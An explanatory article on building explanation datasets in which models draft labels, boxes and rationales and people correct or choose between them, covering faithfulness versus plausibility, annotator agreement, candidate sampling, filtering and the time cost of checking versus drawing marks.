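# Building explanation datasets with model proposals and human correction

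## What an explanation dataset contains and why models now write the first draft

An explanation dataset is a collection of items, each with a label and a recorded reason for that label, called a rationale. The items can be sentences, photographs, charts or physics problems. The rationale can be a marked region, a sentence or a worked solution. Researchers use these datasets both to train models to explain their answers and to test the explanations that models already give.

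People used to write almost all rationales. Of the 65 datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed in *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), more than nine in ten came from crowdworkers, students, experts or the researchers themselves. In many newer projects, a model (the proposer) drafts a label, a marked region or a rationale, and people correct the draft or choose between several. A draft remains a proposal until a person has judged it.

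### A single record

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, built a dataset of photographs altered by instruction-based editors, programs that change a picture from a written instruction. In one record, an editor changed the tortoise on a road sign to a snail and changed the lettering too. The record below is based on that one, but its box, wording and two candidate explanations are illustrative.

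| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Photograph of a road with a yellow warning sign |
| Label | Edited |
| Localisation | Box round the sign: left 410, top 220, right 590, bottom 470, on a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction |
| Rationale | The snail has one flat fill, and a patch of yellow behind the lettering is brighter than the rest of the sign. |
| Candidate A | The rationale above |
| Candidate B | The sign's shadow falls the wrong way and its metal edge has an unnatural texture. |
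| Preferred | A |

Localisation means marking where the evidence is. Candidate B names the right object but cites details that are not in the photograph. The two candidates and the choice between them form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same item with one marked as better. Developers use preference pairs to train models.

Real records also have other fields. Nguyen and colleagues add a plausible purpose for each edit (for the road sign, tampering with a document or text) and a severity from 0 to 3 (here 2). *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether models understand visible defects in generated images, includes the type of defect, a description of its location, a box and a statement of the evidence. Its annotators also write wrong answers, such as the right defect in the wrong place, so that a model cannot score well by getting only half of the answer right.

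### Three forms of rationale

Marked evidence is the simplest form: a box or mask in an image, or a span of words in a text. It should be compact and sufficient, meaning that the marked part alone supports the label. Some datasets also ask for comprehensiveness, which means marking all the evidence. If a film review contains the word "great" twice, marking one occurrence is a valid justification, but a model may have relied on the other, which makes it hard to check the mark against the model. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that some labels have no evidence to mark, such as the label that a comment contains no personal attack. Edited photographs pose a similar problem. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' records, the editor has removed a speedboat from a lake, and the claims can only describe the strangely uniform water that fills the gap.

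Free-text explanations can include facts that don't appear in the item and so can't be highlighted. For example, one dataset in the 2021 review pairs a sentence about a dog running on a track with the statement that the dog runs around its yard. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." But the quality of free text is harder to control, because two good explanations of the same label may share hardly any words.

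Reasoning steps break the rationale into parts that a person can check one at a time. For each worked solution in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators judged whether the final answer was correct and, independently, which numbered step was the first to contain a false statement. They marked that step even if a later step repaired the mistake. A solution could therefore have both a correct answer and a marked error, while a dataset of answers alone would record it only as correct.

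The forms suit different uses. Testers can compare a model's own highlights against marked evidence. Developers can use free text to train models to explain themselves to readers, and reasoning steps to reward sound work as well as right answers. Rationales can also train a model that grades other models. In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) started from human annotations of fake images and had a model write rationales at five levels of quality. They used these to build 20,625 rated examples and 41,250 pairs, on which they trained a judge of deepfake explanations.

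### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the model's answer. The edited photographs show how a rationale can have one without the other.

Nguyen and colleagues trained detectors on their dataset, then tested what the detectors respond to. They made several versions of 630 edits. In one, they undid the edit by restoring that region of the editor's output from the original photograph. In another, they pasted only the edited region onto the original. They then measured how well each detector told each version from the original, using AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random altered image above a random original one (50% is guessing). A detector named TruFor reached 82.4% on the version with the edit undone and 71.9% on the version with only the edit. It had mainly learned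 to detect the faint trace that the editor leaves everywhere when it regenerates the whole picture.

If someone published that detector's "edited" verdict on the road sign with the rationale from the table, the rationale would give the wrong reason for the verdict. Readers would still find it convincing, and rightly so, because the flat fill and the bright patch are visible.

A rationale can also influence a model's verdict and still be false. The same researchers trained a model to write its reasoning before its verdict, then painted over the region the reasoning cited. The verdict changed to "authentic" for 76.6% of the edited photographs, compared with 36.9% when they painted over a random region of the same shape, so the cited region did affect the verdict. But the effect was nearly as large on authentic photographs that the model had wrongly called edited, where there was no edit to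 cite, and the model's AUC was 53.1%, close to chance.

An annotator can judge by reading whether a rationale is convincing and whether its evidence is visible, but checking faithfulness requires interventions on the model like the ones above. Most dataset rationales do not try to record how a model reached its answer. *Think Before You Locate* (2026), on finding regions in medical images, describes a pipeline that gives the rationale-writing model the correct box in advance. Without the box, the model might argue fluently for the wrong region, and a student model would learn from that argument. The drawback is that every rationale explains a known answer and leaves out the search for it. Similarly, the road-sign rationale gives a good reason for the label, but a model trained on it may not use that reason.

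### How far annotators agree

Plausibility is a judgement, so a dataset's builders need to know whether different people judge alike. Inter-annotator agreement measures how far people who work independently give the same answer, beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

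where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance.

Raw agreement overstates annotators' reliability when most proposals are acceptable, as they are with a good proposer. Suppose two annotators rate the acceptability of 100 rationales, giving each an overall yes or no on whether it is good enough to keep. Both say yes to 80, both say no to 5, and they split on 15, so raw agreement is 85%. But 175 of their 200 answers are "yes", so two answers drawn at random from the pool would differ only about 22% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32. With an even balance of yes and no answers, the same 85% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.70.

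An alpha of 0 means that the annotators agree no more than they would by chance. At 0.4 they disagree 60% as often as they would by chance, and at 0.8 only 20% as often. Verbal grades for these values mean little without the number, because cutoffs vary by field. Social scientists commonly rely on data at 0.8 or above, draw tentative conclusions down to 0.667 and discard the rest. Cutoffs in other fields are more lenient. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric validation of the Spanish version of the SBAR-LA*, which tests a scoring rubric for nursing simulation, uses a scale on which 0.40 to 0.59 is moderate and only lower values are poor.

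Alpha also cannot separate systematic bias from random error, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. A value of 0.4 could come from one annotator who is consistently stricter than the other or from two who are careless. Even perfect agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two annotators who both mistake every flat fill for a sign of editing will agree with each other.

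Agreement between people judging explanations often falls below the minimum that social scientists accept. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers which of two explanations they preferred, and alpha ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. Kuckreja and colleagues had two experts choose between rationales for 100 images and found much higher agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (a related coefficient for two raters) of about 0.80. This is probably partly because their pipeline deliberately wrote rationales of different quality, which made the choices easier.

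### From author to judge

Three influential early explanation datasets were written by hand. e-SNLI (2018) has explanations for about 569,000 sentence pairs in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. CoS-E (2019) explains answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions, and its later version has 10,962 items. ECQA (2021) provided new explanations for the same kind of question, largely because CoS-E's were so poor.

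Two examples from CoS-E show how poor the explanations can be. One question asks for the result of applying for a job, and the correct choice is "being employed". The explanation reads "being employed applying for job", which is ungrammatical and circular. Another explanation, "rivers flow trough valleys" (misspelling in the original), is attached to 529 items and is probably the work of a single annotator. ECQA also asked its writers to explain why the wrong choices are wrong. For the job question, the explanation has a sensible sentence about interviews, then says that applying "may not result in the other options", without giving a reason.

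e-SNLI had tighter controls. Its makers drew up 56 stock templates and discarded explanations that matched them, yet the finished dataset still largely follows 28 others. Wiegreffe and Marasović do not count this wholly as a fault. If people naturally explain a task in a few set patterns, they argue, the dataset should adopt the structure openly. They are more worried by the small pool of writers. Each e-SNLI worker wrote 860 explanations on average, and a model can learn the habits of a few prolific people in place of the task.

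Wiegreffe and colleagues say that good hand-written explanations are difficult and expensive to collect, and that even meticulous crowdsourcing often fails to produce logical and grammatical ones. Similarly, Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* that reliance on human experts severely limited the amount of reasoning data.

Wiegreffe and Marasović had already recommended gathering candidate explanations cheaply and having people edit or at least judge them. They cited an experiment on inference data in which editing existing sentences left fewer of the accidental patterns that models exploit than writing new ones did. At the time, the candidates came from crowdworkers or automatic extraction, but language models soon supplied better ones. In 2021, crowdworkers already preferred GPT-3's explanations to CoS-E's. Wiegreffe and colleagues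 therefore had annotators judge explanations instead of writing them. Making a yes-or-no judgement takes less time than writing a paragraph, so a project can collect several per item and use agreement statistics to find careless annotators, which is hard to do with free prose.

### Human only, model only, or both

Having people write explanations without a model makes most sense where reasons differ from person to person. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked 48 people to label sentence pairs and explain their own labels, whereas e-SNLI's workers explained labels they were given. In about 13% of the items, people chose the same label for different reasons. In one pair, a speaker is sick of winter and the statement is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators called it a contradiction, one because the speaker was talking about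 winter, the other because someone who hates dead foliage presumably loves summer. The GPT-3 model in the study did not show that range. It is now several generations old, so the comparison is dated, but only annotators can report why they chose a label. This approach limited the study's scale to 1,415 explanations for 122 items. A project that cannot use it throughout can still keep a human-only control, a sample annotated by people who never saw the model's proposals.

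Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, generated and verified reasoning for 242,000 edits without human involvement. One model received the original photograph, the edited one and the instruction, and wrote claims about visible evidence. A second model, from a different family, received only the edited image, and the pipeline dropped any claim that this model could not confirm. Two reviewers then rated a sample of 200 rationales and found 19.3% fully acceptable, 63% partly acceptable and 17.8% unacceptable. These ratings may be too favorable, because the review screen displayed a model's assessments. Most errors resembled candidate B, with the right object but unsupported claims about texture or lighting. Such noise may be tolerable for training a detector, but someone who wants each rationale to be true would have to reject or repair about four in five.

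Hybrid pipelines are designed to keep most of the scale of model generation while people do the looking and judging. For *ManipShield* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators compared 100,000 edited images with their originals, drew boxes and recorded the cues that gave each edit away. GPT-4o turned the boxes and cues into prose, which people then reviewed and revised. Kuckreja and colleagues followed a similar order, in which people supplied boxes and short notes and a smaller model then wrote the rationale.

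In other projects, a model writes the first draft. For the olympiad problems in *OMIBench* (2026), annotators with competition experience passed a 30-item test against expert answers, then verified and refined every model-written rationale. In *AVFakeBench* (2025), people checked the plausibility, correctness and clarity of model-written explanations for 12,000 forged or genuine clips. In *RADAR* (2025), a dataset of questions about charts, two annotators corrected reasoning drafted by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then drew their own boxes. Their kappa on the reasoning was above 0.8, while their boxes for the answers overlapped by only about half. The two measures are not comparable, but working from the same draft may well have raised the kappa through anchoring, the tendency of a suggestion to influence later judgement.

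Whether a person or a model writes the first draft, the human work is to correct the localisation, judge the reasoning and choose the better answer. For the road sign, the annotator tightens a box that includes some of the verge, checks that the yellow patch is brighter, and picks candidate A over candidate B.

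## Generating candidate explanations

When a model writes the first draft, the people running the project decide before annotation begins what to show the model, which examples to put in its prompt, how many candidates to draw, and which candidates to discard unread. Wiegreffe and colleagues conducted the founding study. Their proposer was the original GPT-3, which had about 175 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. They tested it on 250 items each from CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice questions that CoS-E and ECQA explain, and SNLI, the sentence pairs that e-SNLI explains. Three crowdworkers made each judgement.

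### What to show the proposer

The proposer can receive the item alone, the item with its correct label, or the item with both the label and the marked evidence.

A model given only the item has to solve the task as well as explain its answer, so when its answer is wrong, it writes a rationale for that wrong answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *So-Fake* from a detector they built for social-media images. One component, which examines the image and writes an opinion, wrote that a picture of a person in a white shirt and blue tie had even lighting and no signs of tampering. The full system concluded that someone had edited the figure. When that component worked alone on tampered images from editors not included in its training, it chose the right label only 37.5% of the time, so more than six in ten of its rationales would have supported the wrong label.

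Showing the model the correct label removes that problem. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts while building a collection of 252,507 Chinese-language rationales for tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. Given only the text, the model wrote brief rationales that considered a single angle and sometimes reached the wrong answer. When the prompt included the correct label, the rationales were fuller and more coherent, probably because the model no longer had to solve the task as well as explain the answer.

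Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the correct label, but they did so because raters in pilot studies marked down explanations of labels they disagreed with. They therefore told raters in the final instructions to treat the label as correct, and they hid the other answer choices.

The drawback is that a good rationale is no longer evidence that the label is right. When GPT-3 had to choose the labels itself, it got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the SNLI pairs right. Yet when it explained the correct labels, raters found its explanations about as acceptable for the items it had got wrong as for the others. People can also write sensible explanations that make doubtful labels look sound. For a CommonsenseQA question about what people sometimes do when they find a good deal, the recorded answer is "fight each other". In an example written for the prompt, the researchers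 explained this answer by saying that sales like Black Friday offer limited stock and that shoppers may come to blows over it.

It is less clear whether a model defends a plainly wrong label just as fluently. Shi and colleagues show a case in which the proposer received a wrong label and wrote a repetitive, confused rationale that misread the text. An annotator would probably catch that. Wrong but defensible labels are the dangerous ones, because it is easy to write a good sentence in their favor.

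The remedy is to check the labels first. Shi and colleagues had three commercial models vote on each label and kept the items where the majority agreed with it. A person then checked samples of the disputed items to avoid discarding everything that was hard for the models.

A prompt can also let the proposer decline. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) gave GPT-4o a question and an intention, such as "Have you done your homework?" and scolding, and asked for a scene in which the question would carry that meaning. The model could abstain if no plausible scene existed, and it did so when the intention was to promise something. Readers then saw the scenes without the intention and chose between five meanings. Their consensus matched the intended meaning 81% of the time. A similar test could work for rationales, with readers seeing the cited evidence without the label and choosing which label it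 supports.

### Giving the model the evidence

Huang and colleagues give the proposer the most information. It only has to put the evidence it receives into words, without inferring the label or the location.

They can do this because they made the tampered images themselves. One model captioned a photograph, a program picked an object from the caption and outlined it, and an editing model repainted the outlined area. The outline therefore records where the edit was meant to go. Claude Opus 4.8 writes each rationale from the image, its label and a fixed prompt. For tampered images, it also receives the outline and describes only that region. For fully synthetic images, it describes traces of generation across the picture, and for real images, it describes signs that a camera took them.

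Five trained annotators then review every draft under a shared guideline. They check whether each cue is visible in the image, whether it fits the label and outline, and whether the wording is clear. They keep cues that a majority supports, revise or remove the rest, and discard any rationale they cannot repair. Suppose a draft for the road sign cited the snail's flat fill, the bright patch behind the lettering and a shadow falling the wrong way. If all five annotators could see the flat fill, four could see the bright patch and one could see the shadow, they would remove the shadow from the rationale.

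This method produced 6,000 reference rationales, half for validation images and half for a harder test set of images from unfamiliar generators. Each rationale was reviewed five times, for a total of 30,000 reviews. Doing the same for the whole dataset of about two million images would require about ten million.

The outline marks where to look, but the model still has to name something wrong there, and a skilful edit may leave no visible flaw. Nguyen and colleagues' proposer was also given the content of the edit, and most of its errors were unsupported claims about the right object. The majority vote guards against such claims, so a project that copies only the prompt loses that protection.

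### Which examples to put in the prompt

Wiegreffe and colleagues included between 8 and 24 worked examples in each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 115. At first the explanations in these examples came from the crowd-written datasets. The researchers then wrote their own for the same 115 items. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favored GPT-3's explanation, followed by the percentage that favored the crowdworker's; the rest were ties. The last column adds a filter, described below.

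| Crowd-written dataset | Crowdworkers' examples | Researchers' examples | Researchers' examples plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 to 20.3 | 78.9 to 7.2 | 93.5 to 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 to 52.7 | 45.7 to 44.5 | 70.1 to 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 to 63.6 | 40.7 to 49.6 | 43.2 to 49.9 |

After researchers rewrote the 115 explanations used as prompt examples, GPT-3's explanations went from clearly losing to ECQA's to tying with them. Raters also preferred the outputs based on the researchers' examples to those based on the original ones, by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E, 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA and 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI. The model had been copying its examples, including their flaws. When prompted with CoS-E explanations, for instance, it reproduced the misspelling in "rivers flow trough valleys".

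The ECQA results warrant some caution because the raters could not see the wrong choices, so ECQA's sentences about those choices would have looked superfluous. Agreement on the final ECQA comparison was also close to chance, with an alpha of 0.05.

To understand the preferences, the researchers had workers rate explanations on seven qualities. The workers first read each explanation by itself and judged whether it was grammatical, whether it was true, and whether they could judge its truth without more context (its "generality"). They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added information, whether that information supported the label, whether there was enough of it, and whether the explanation was acceptable overall. Mean ratings run from −1 to 1. For the amount of information, −1 is too little, 0 is enough and 1 is too much. The second column gives each quality's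 rank correlation with acceptability, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Quality | Correlation with acceptability | GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3 on SNLI | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.31 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Generality | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Support for the label | 0.22 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
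| Factuality | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| New information | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Acceptability | | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-3 produced clean, true sentences that often contained little information. For a question about why a bladder is empty immediately after someone has used the toilet, it generated "After peeing, the bladder is empty." The correlations suggest why annotators can accept such a sentence. All of them are weak, so no single quality decides acceptability, but acceptability correlates most with grammar and hardly at all with new information. A project that needs informative rationales has to ask annotators about new information separately, because acceptability judgments don't measure it.

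Newer models need examples less. When Shi and colleagues added eight high-quality examples to a prompt that already had the correct label, the overall quality of the rationales did not improve. They became more thorough, but also longer, stiffer and more alike, which is a drawback in training data. Adding written criteria for each label similarly reduced variety but kept the rationales closer to the text, so the researchers included criteria in a fifth of their prompts.

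A small set of human-made examples is still useful for choosing between prompts and for estimating the correction work before thousands of items go to annotators. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) needed a model to highlight the words that justify a label. For each of two tasks, Mihaila annotated about 30 sentences by hand, refined the instructions against them and compared seven versions of the prompt. For judgements of grammar, the best version found 92% of the words that people had marked, and 85% of its highlights were correct. For the sentiment of film reviews, the figures were 77% and 58%, so annotators would have to remove about four in ten highlights even with the best prompt.

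### How many candidates to draw

A language model can generate text greedily, choosing the most likely next word each time, or by sampling, choosing words at random in proportion to their probability. Only sampling gives a different text on each run. Wiegreffe and colleagues generated one greedy and four sampled explanations per item and had three people judge each explanation.

All three people accepted the greedy explanation for 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA items. Sampled explanations were worse, with a unanimous yes for only 25.1%. But an item needs only one good candidate. If the five draws were independent, the share of items with at least one unanimously acceptable explanation would be

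$$1-(1-0.463)(1-0.251)^4 \approx 0.83$$

The study found 79.5%. For SNLI, the figures are 31.5% for greedy explanations and 11.3% for sampled ones. The same formula then gives 58%, while the study found 51.2%.

The draws fall short because they are not independent. Items differ in difficulty, so if the first candidate fails on an item, the others are likely to fail too. Suppose a sampled explanation succeeds a quarter of the time on every item. Four samples then yield at least one success on 68% of items. Now suppose the rate is 45% on half the items and 5% on the other half. The average is still a quarter, but four samples yield at least one success on only 55% of items, because more of the successes fall on items that already have one. The raters may have added to the effect. They judged explanations five at a time, so one rater who disliked the label or was simply strict could prevent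 all five from getting unanimous approval.

Returns also diminish quickly. If candidates were independent, the CommonsenseQA figure would rise from 46% with one candidate to 60%, 70%, 77% and 83% with two, three, four and five. The real gains are smaller, and someone has to read every candidate. Reading a set of five took only 35 to 39 seconds here. The scene writers for Arai and Ren took just over two minutes per scene, though that was a different and more inventive task.

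The acceptance threshold matters as much as the number of candidates. If two votes out of three are enough, the greedy explanation alone passes for 77.9% of CommonsenseQA items. That is nearly as many items as have a passing explanation among five candidates when the vote must be unanimous. With five candidates and the two-vote threshold, 97.7% of items have at least one explanation that passes.

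If a model's first draft succeeds 90% of the time, a second draft from the same model can raise the success rate by at most ten percentage points, and it is likely to fail where the first did. Drafts from different models should fail together less often, which is one reason to use a jury of models, as was done for the detector AIGI-Holmes.

### What to discard before a person looks

Simple rules can filter out the worst drafts. Shi and colleagues removed rationales in which the model refused to answer and those that, combined with their label, exceeded 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also rewrote by hand phrases such as "supports the given label", which would teach a model trained on them to write as though it had been given the answer.

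A label-agreement filter drops a rationale if the label it arrives at differs from the recorded one. How much agreement proves depends on whether the proposer had seen the recorded label. Mihaila had Claude 3.5 Sonnet predict the label, highlight the words that justified it and add a brief explanation, then kept only the items where the prediction was correct. Agreement is independent evidence for the label in that case, because the model had not been given it. Shi and colleagues' proposer already had the label, so their filter could only catch drafts that still reached a different conclusion, as some did.

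The independent version also discards every item that the model gets wrong, which leaves the dataset short of hard cases. Applied to GPT-3's answers, it would have removed about half of the CommonsenseQA questions, although GPT-3's explanations for those were about as acceptable as for the others once it had the correct label. It also keeps right answers with bad reasons, like the worked solutions with a correct result and a false step. When the model's answer and the label disagree, it is better to have a person check the label, and then have the model generate the rationale with the checked label in the prompt.

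Neither kind of filter assesses the quality of the explanation, so Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model on annotators' yes-or-no judgements. Given a question, its correct answer and an explanation, the model predicted whether people would accept the explanation. The pipeline then kept the highest-scoring of the five candidates. The table shows how often, for the test items, each method picked an explanation that all annotators found acceptable.

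| Method of choosing | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Highest probability according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that reads only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Filter trained on one judgement per explanation | 57.4% | 38.5% |
| Filter trained on three judgements per explanation | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The filter closed about a quarter of the gap between GPT-3's ranking and a perfect choice on CommonsenseQA, and about a third on SNLI. It was trained on roughly 5,000 explanations per task. Tripling the number of judgements per explanation added 2.5 points on one task and almost nothing on the other, and both gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the results. A project with a fixed budget would probably do better to collect one judgement each on more explanations.

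The filter without access to the question did surprisingly well, so part of what annotators reward can be detected without the question. But the full filter learned more than the preferences of its particular annotators. When a new group judged the SNLI test items, the full filter picked a unanimously acceptable explanation slightly less often (35.0%, down from 38.7%) but was slightly better at ranking acceptable explanations above unacceptable ones.

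The filter also chose more substantial explanations than GPT-3's own ranking did. For example, one question asks where there would be an auditorium with a single person speaking, and the answer is "university campus". The explanation GPT-3 ranked highest was that auditoriums are for lectures, with no mention of a university. The filter chose one that said campuses often use auditoriums for lectures. Among the CommonsenseQA items where the filter chose something other than the greedy explanation, the mean rating for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and support for the label from 0.5 to 0.9. Grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8 and factuality from 0.8 to 0.7. The drop in factuality is small, but it affects the drafts that annotators receive, and more informative explanations contain more claims that could be wrong.

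### Model-written and human-written explanations now

GPT-3's explanations beat the human-written ones in ECQA only with good examples and a filter, and they never beat those in e-SNLI. Model-written explanations win most of the more recent comparisons, but the margin depends on who the judges are and what they value.

The largest margin comes from a test judged by five language models and no humans. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) compared human experts' comments on 200 documents with annotations from a model trained to point out signs of machine-written text. The model's annotations won 72.3% of the blind comparisons, but they were also about 24% longer than the experts' comments. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the word count of an explanation correlated with its rating at 0.46 for human raters and 0.51 for models. Some of the 72.3% may therefore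 reflect a preference for longer text.

*Show, Don't TELL* used several judges to reduce bias. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) used no model judges, because ChatGPT might favor its own writing. Instead, six people rated explanations of whether rumors were true. They found ChatGPT's explanations more informative and persuasive than those of human experts, and about equally sound. The comparison covered only ten rumors, so the result is suggestive at best.

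*Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work on programming questions, which found that model-written answers often contained errors, but that users sometimes preferred them because they were well written. Human-written explanations are not a reliable standard either, as CoS-E shows. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) therefore applies the same rubric to human and model explanations and does not treat the human ones as the gold standard.

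People still add variety, though the evidence is mixed. Arai and Ren had annotators compare human-written scenes with GPT-4o's for the same question and intention. The annotators judged the model's scene more novel in 37% of cases and the human one in 22%, with no clear preference in most of the rest. The human scenes conveyed their intended meaning more reliably. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), which collects explanations of how an ordinary image could lead to an unlikely outcome, describes human explanations as more diverse than GPT-4o's. These findings are compatible, because a model can produce an unusual scene when the prompt assigns it an unusual intention and still give similar reasons when the prompt doesn't.

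*Multimodal UNcommonsense* also scored how specific the explanations were, from 1 to 5. Human explanations averaged 2.29 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.46. About 71% of the human explanations scored 1 or 2, compared with 9% of the model's. But 8.9% of the human explanations earned a 5, compared with only 0.3% of the model's. When GPT-4o rewrote the human explanations to make their logic clearer, the average rose to 3.63, and 6.3% earned a 5. The rewriting removed most of the vague explanations and kept many of the best. As in Huang and colleagues' work, the model was given a reason and put it into words.

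## Correcting where an explanation points

A proposal often includes a location as well as a sentence. The location can be a box, a span of text, a mask that follows the outline of the evidence pixel by pixel, or the number of a step in a worked solution. It makes sense to correct the location first, because a sentence about the wrong region is rarely worth editing.

The annotator can accept a mark, move it, resize it, delete it or add one that the model missed. Accepting or deleting a mark takes a look and a click, while moving or resizing one takes more manual work. Adding one usually takes the most effort, because the annotator has to search the whole item without a mark to show where to look. In the road sign example, the annotator can tighten the box to cut out the verge in seconds, but has to look over the entire photograph to check that the editor changed nothing else.

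### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of how well two marks match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that they share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for marks that don't overlap to 1 for identical marks. A box of 100 by 100 pixels and a copy shifted 20 pixels to the right share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. Shifting the copy 20 pixels down as well lowers it to 0.47. The same shift lowers IoU more for smaller objects. For a box of 40 by 40 pixels, a 20-pixel shift to the right gives 0.33.

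Different faults can produce the same IoU score. If the second box has the same left, right and top edges as the first but extends 50 pixels further down, the IoU is again 0.67. That box contains all the evidence plus some background, while the shifted box misses a fifth of the evidence. For an explanation, the shifted box is usually worse, because a reader may be unable to see why the label is right. A project can distinguish the two faults by also recording what share of the reference region the proposal covers.

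The same formula works for text if one counts characters instead of pixels. If an annotator marked 20 characters, a 30-character highlight that contains all of them scores 0.67.

### How far people agree on the evidence

People agree closely on where to draw boxes around objects. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) had annotators redraw 50,000 boxes without seeing the originals, and the average IoU between the two sets was 0.87. The annotators had a clear rule to draw the smallest box that contains all visible parts of the object. They also saw two correct examples for each of the 600 kinds of object, because even a clear rule left room for doubt. In some parts of the world, annotators included the whole arm when they boxed a "human hand".

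Evidence has no such natural boundary. Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) built *ViDoRe V3*, a test for systems that answer questions from long documents, and had qualified experts box the content on each page that supported the answer. They merged each expert's boxes on a page into one zone and compared the zones between experts. IoU averaged 0.50 over ten document collections, from 0.44 for physics lectures to 0.62 for pharmaceutical reports. The experts typically agreed on which content mattered, but some boxed only the relevant figure and others included its surroundings. The two annotators of *RADAR* reached about the same overlap when they boxed the evidence in charts.

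A project should measure how well people agree on its own task before it sets a threshold for calling proposals wrong or retraining annotators. An IoU of 0.7 is a reasonable minimum for boxes round bicycles, but for evidence in documents it would probably reject most of what a second competent expert would draw. If agreement is low because people choose different amounts of context, the guideline can set a rule, such as boxing the whole table row and not just the cell.

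Loison and colleagues instead allowed for several correct boxes by comparing each model's zone with every expert's separately and keeping the best match. The better of two models still scored 0.09 on F1, a related overlap measure on which the experts averaged 0.60. On pages where the experts' zones overlapped by at least 0.7, that model scored 0.31. Ambiguous pages therefore explain some, but not most, of the gap. The models date from late 2025 and newer ones may do better, but with a proposer that performed like this, annotators would have to draw nearly every box themselves.

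### When checking beats drawing

Whether proposals save time depends on three numbers. Let $c$ be the time to check a proposal, $d$ the time to draw a mark from nothing and $p$ the share of proposals that are acceptable. An annotator who checks every proposal and redraws the rejected ones spends $c+(1-p)d$ per mark on average. Checking is faster than drawing everything when

$$c+(1-p)\,d<d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{d}$$

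For ImageNet, an earlier collection of labelled photographs, annotators took 25.5 seconds to draw a box and 9.0 seconds to check one. At those speeds, proposals save time if more than 35% of them are acceptable.

Kuznetsova and colleagues then cut the drawing time to 7.4 seconds with a technique called extreme clicking. The annotator clicks on the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of the object instead of dragging a rectangle from an imaginary corner. Checking a proposed box takes 9.0 seconds, so proposals no longer save time, even when the box is perfect.

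Checking can get faster too. Trained annotators who only had to accept or reject a box took 3.5 seconds per box, so checking saves time only if more than 47% of the proposed boxes are acceptable. The team's first detector produced acceptable boxes 48% of the time, so checking its boxes and redrawing the rejects would have saved almost no time. After several rounds of retraining on accepted boxes, the rate rose to 70%. At that rate, the formula gives an average time of 5.7 seconds per box, a saving of 23%.

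The project did not get that saving, because its annotators did not redraw rejected boxes but were shown further proposals, up to four in all. Each finished box took 8.5 seconds, about as long as 2.4 checks. The break-even rule applies again after every rejection, so a second proposal is worth showing only if it also has at least a 47% chance of being acceptable, and an object the detector has already boxed badly is likely to be a hard one. After 1.5 million boxes, the team switched to extreme clicking for the other 13.1 million in the training set.

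Annotators can also repair a bad box instead of redrawing it. If a repair takes $e$ seconds, the condition becomes $c+(1-p)e<d$. With the trained annotators' times, proposals are worthwhile whenever repairs take less than 3.9 seconds, even if no proposal is acceptable as it stands, so a good editing tool can matter as much as a good proposer.

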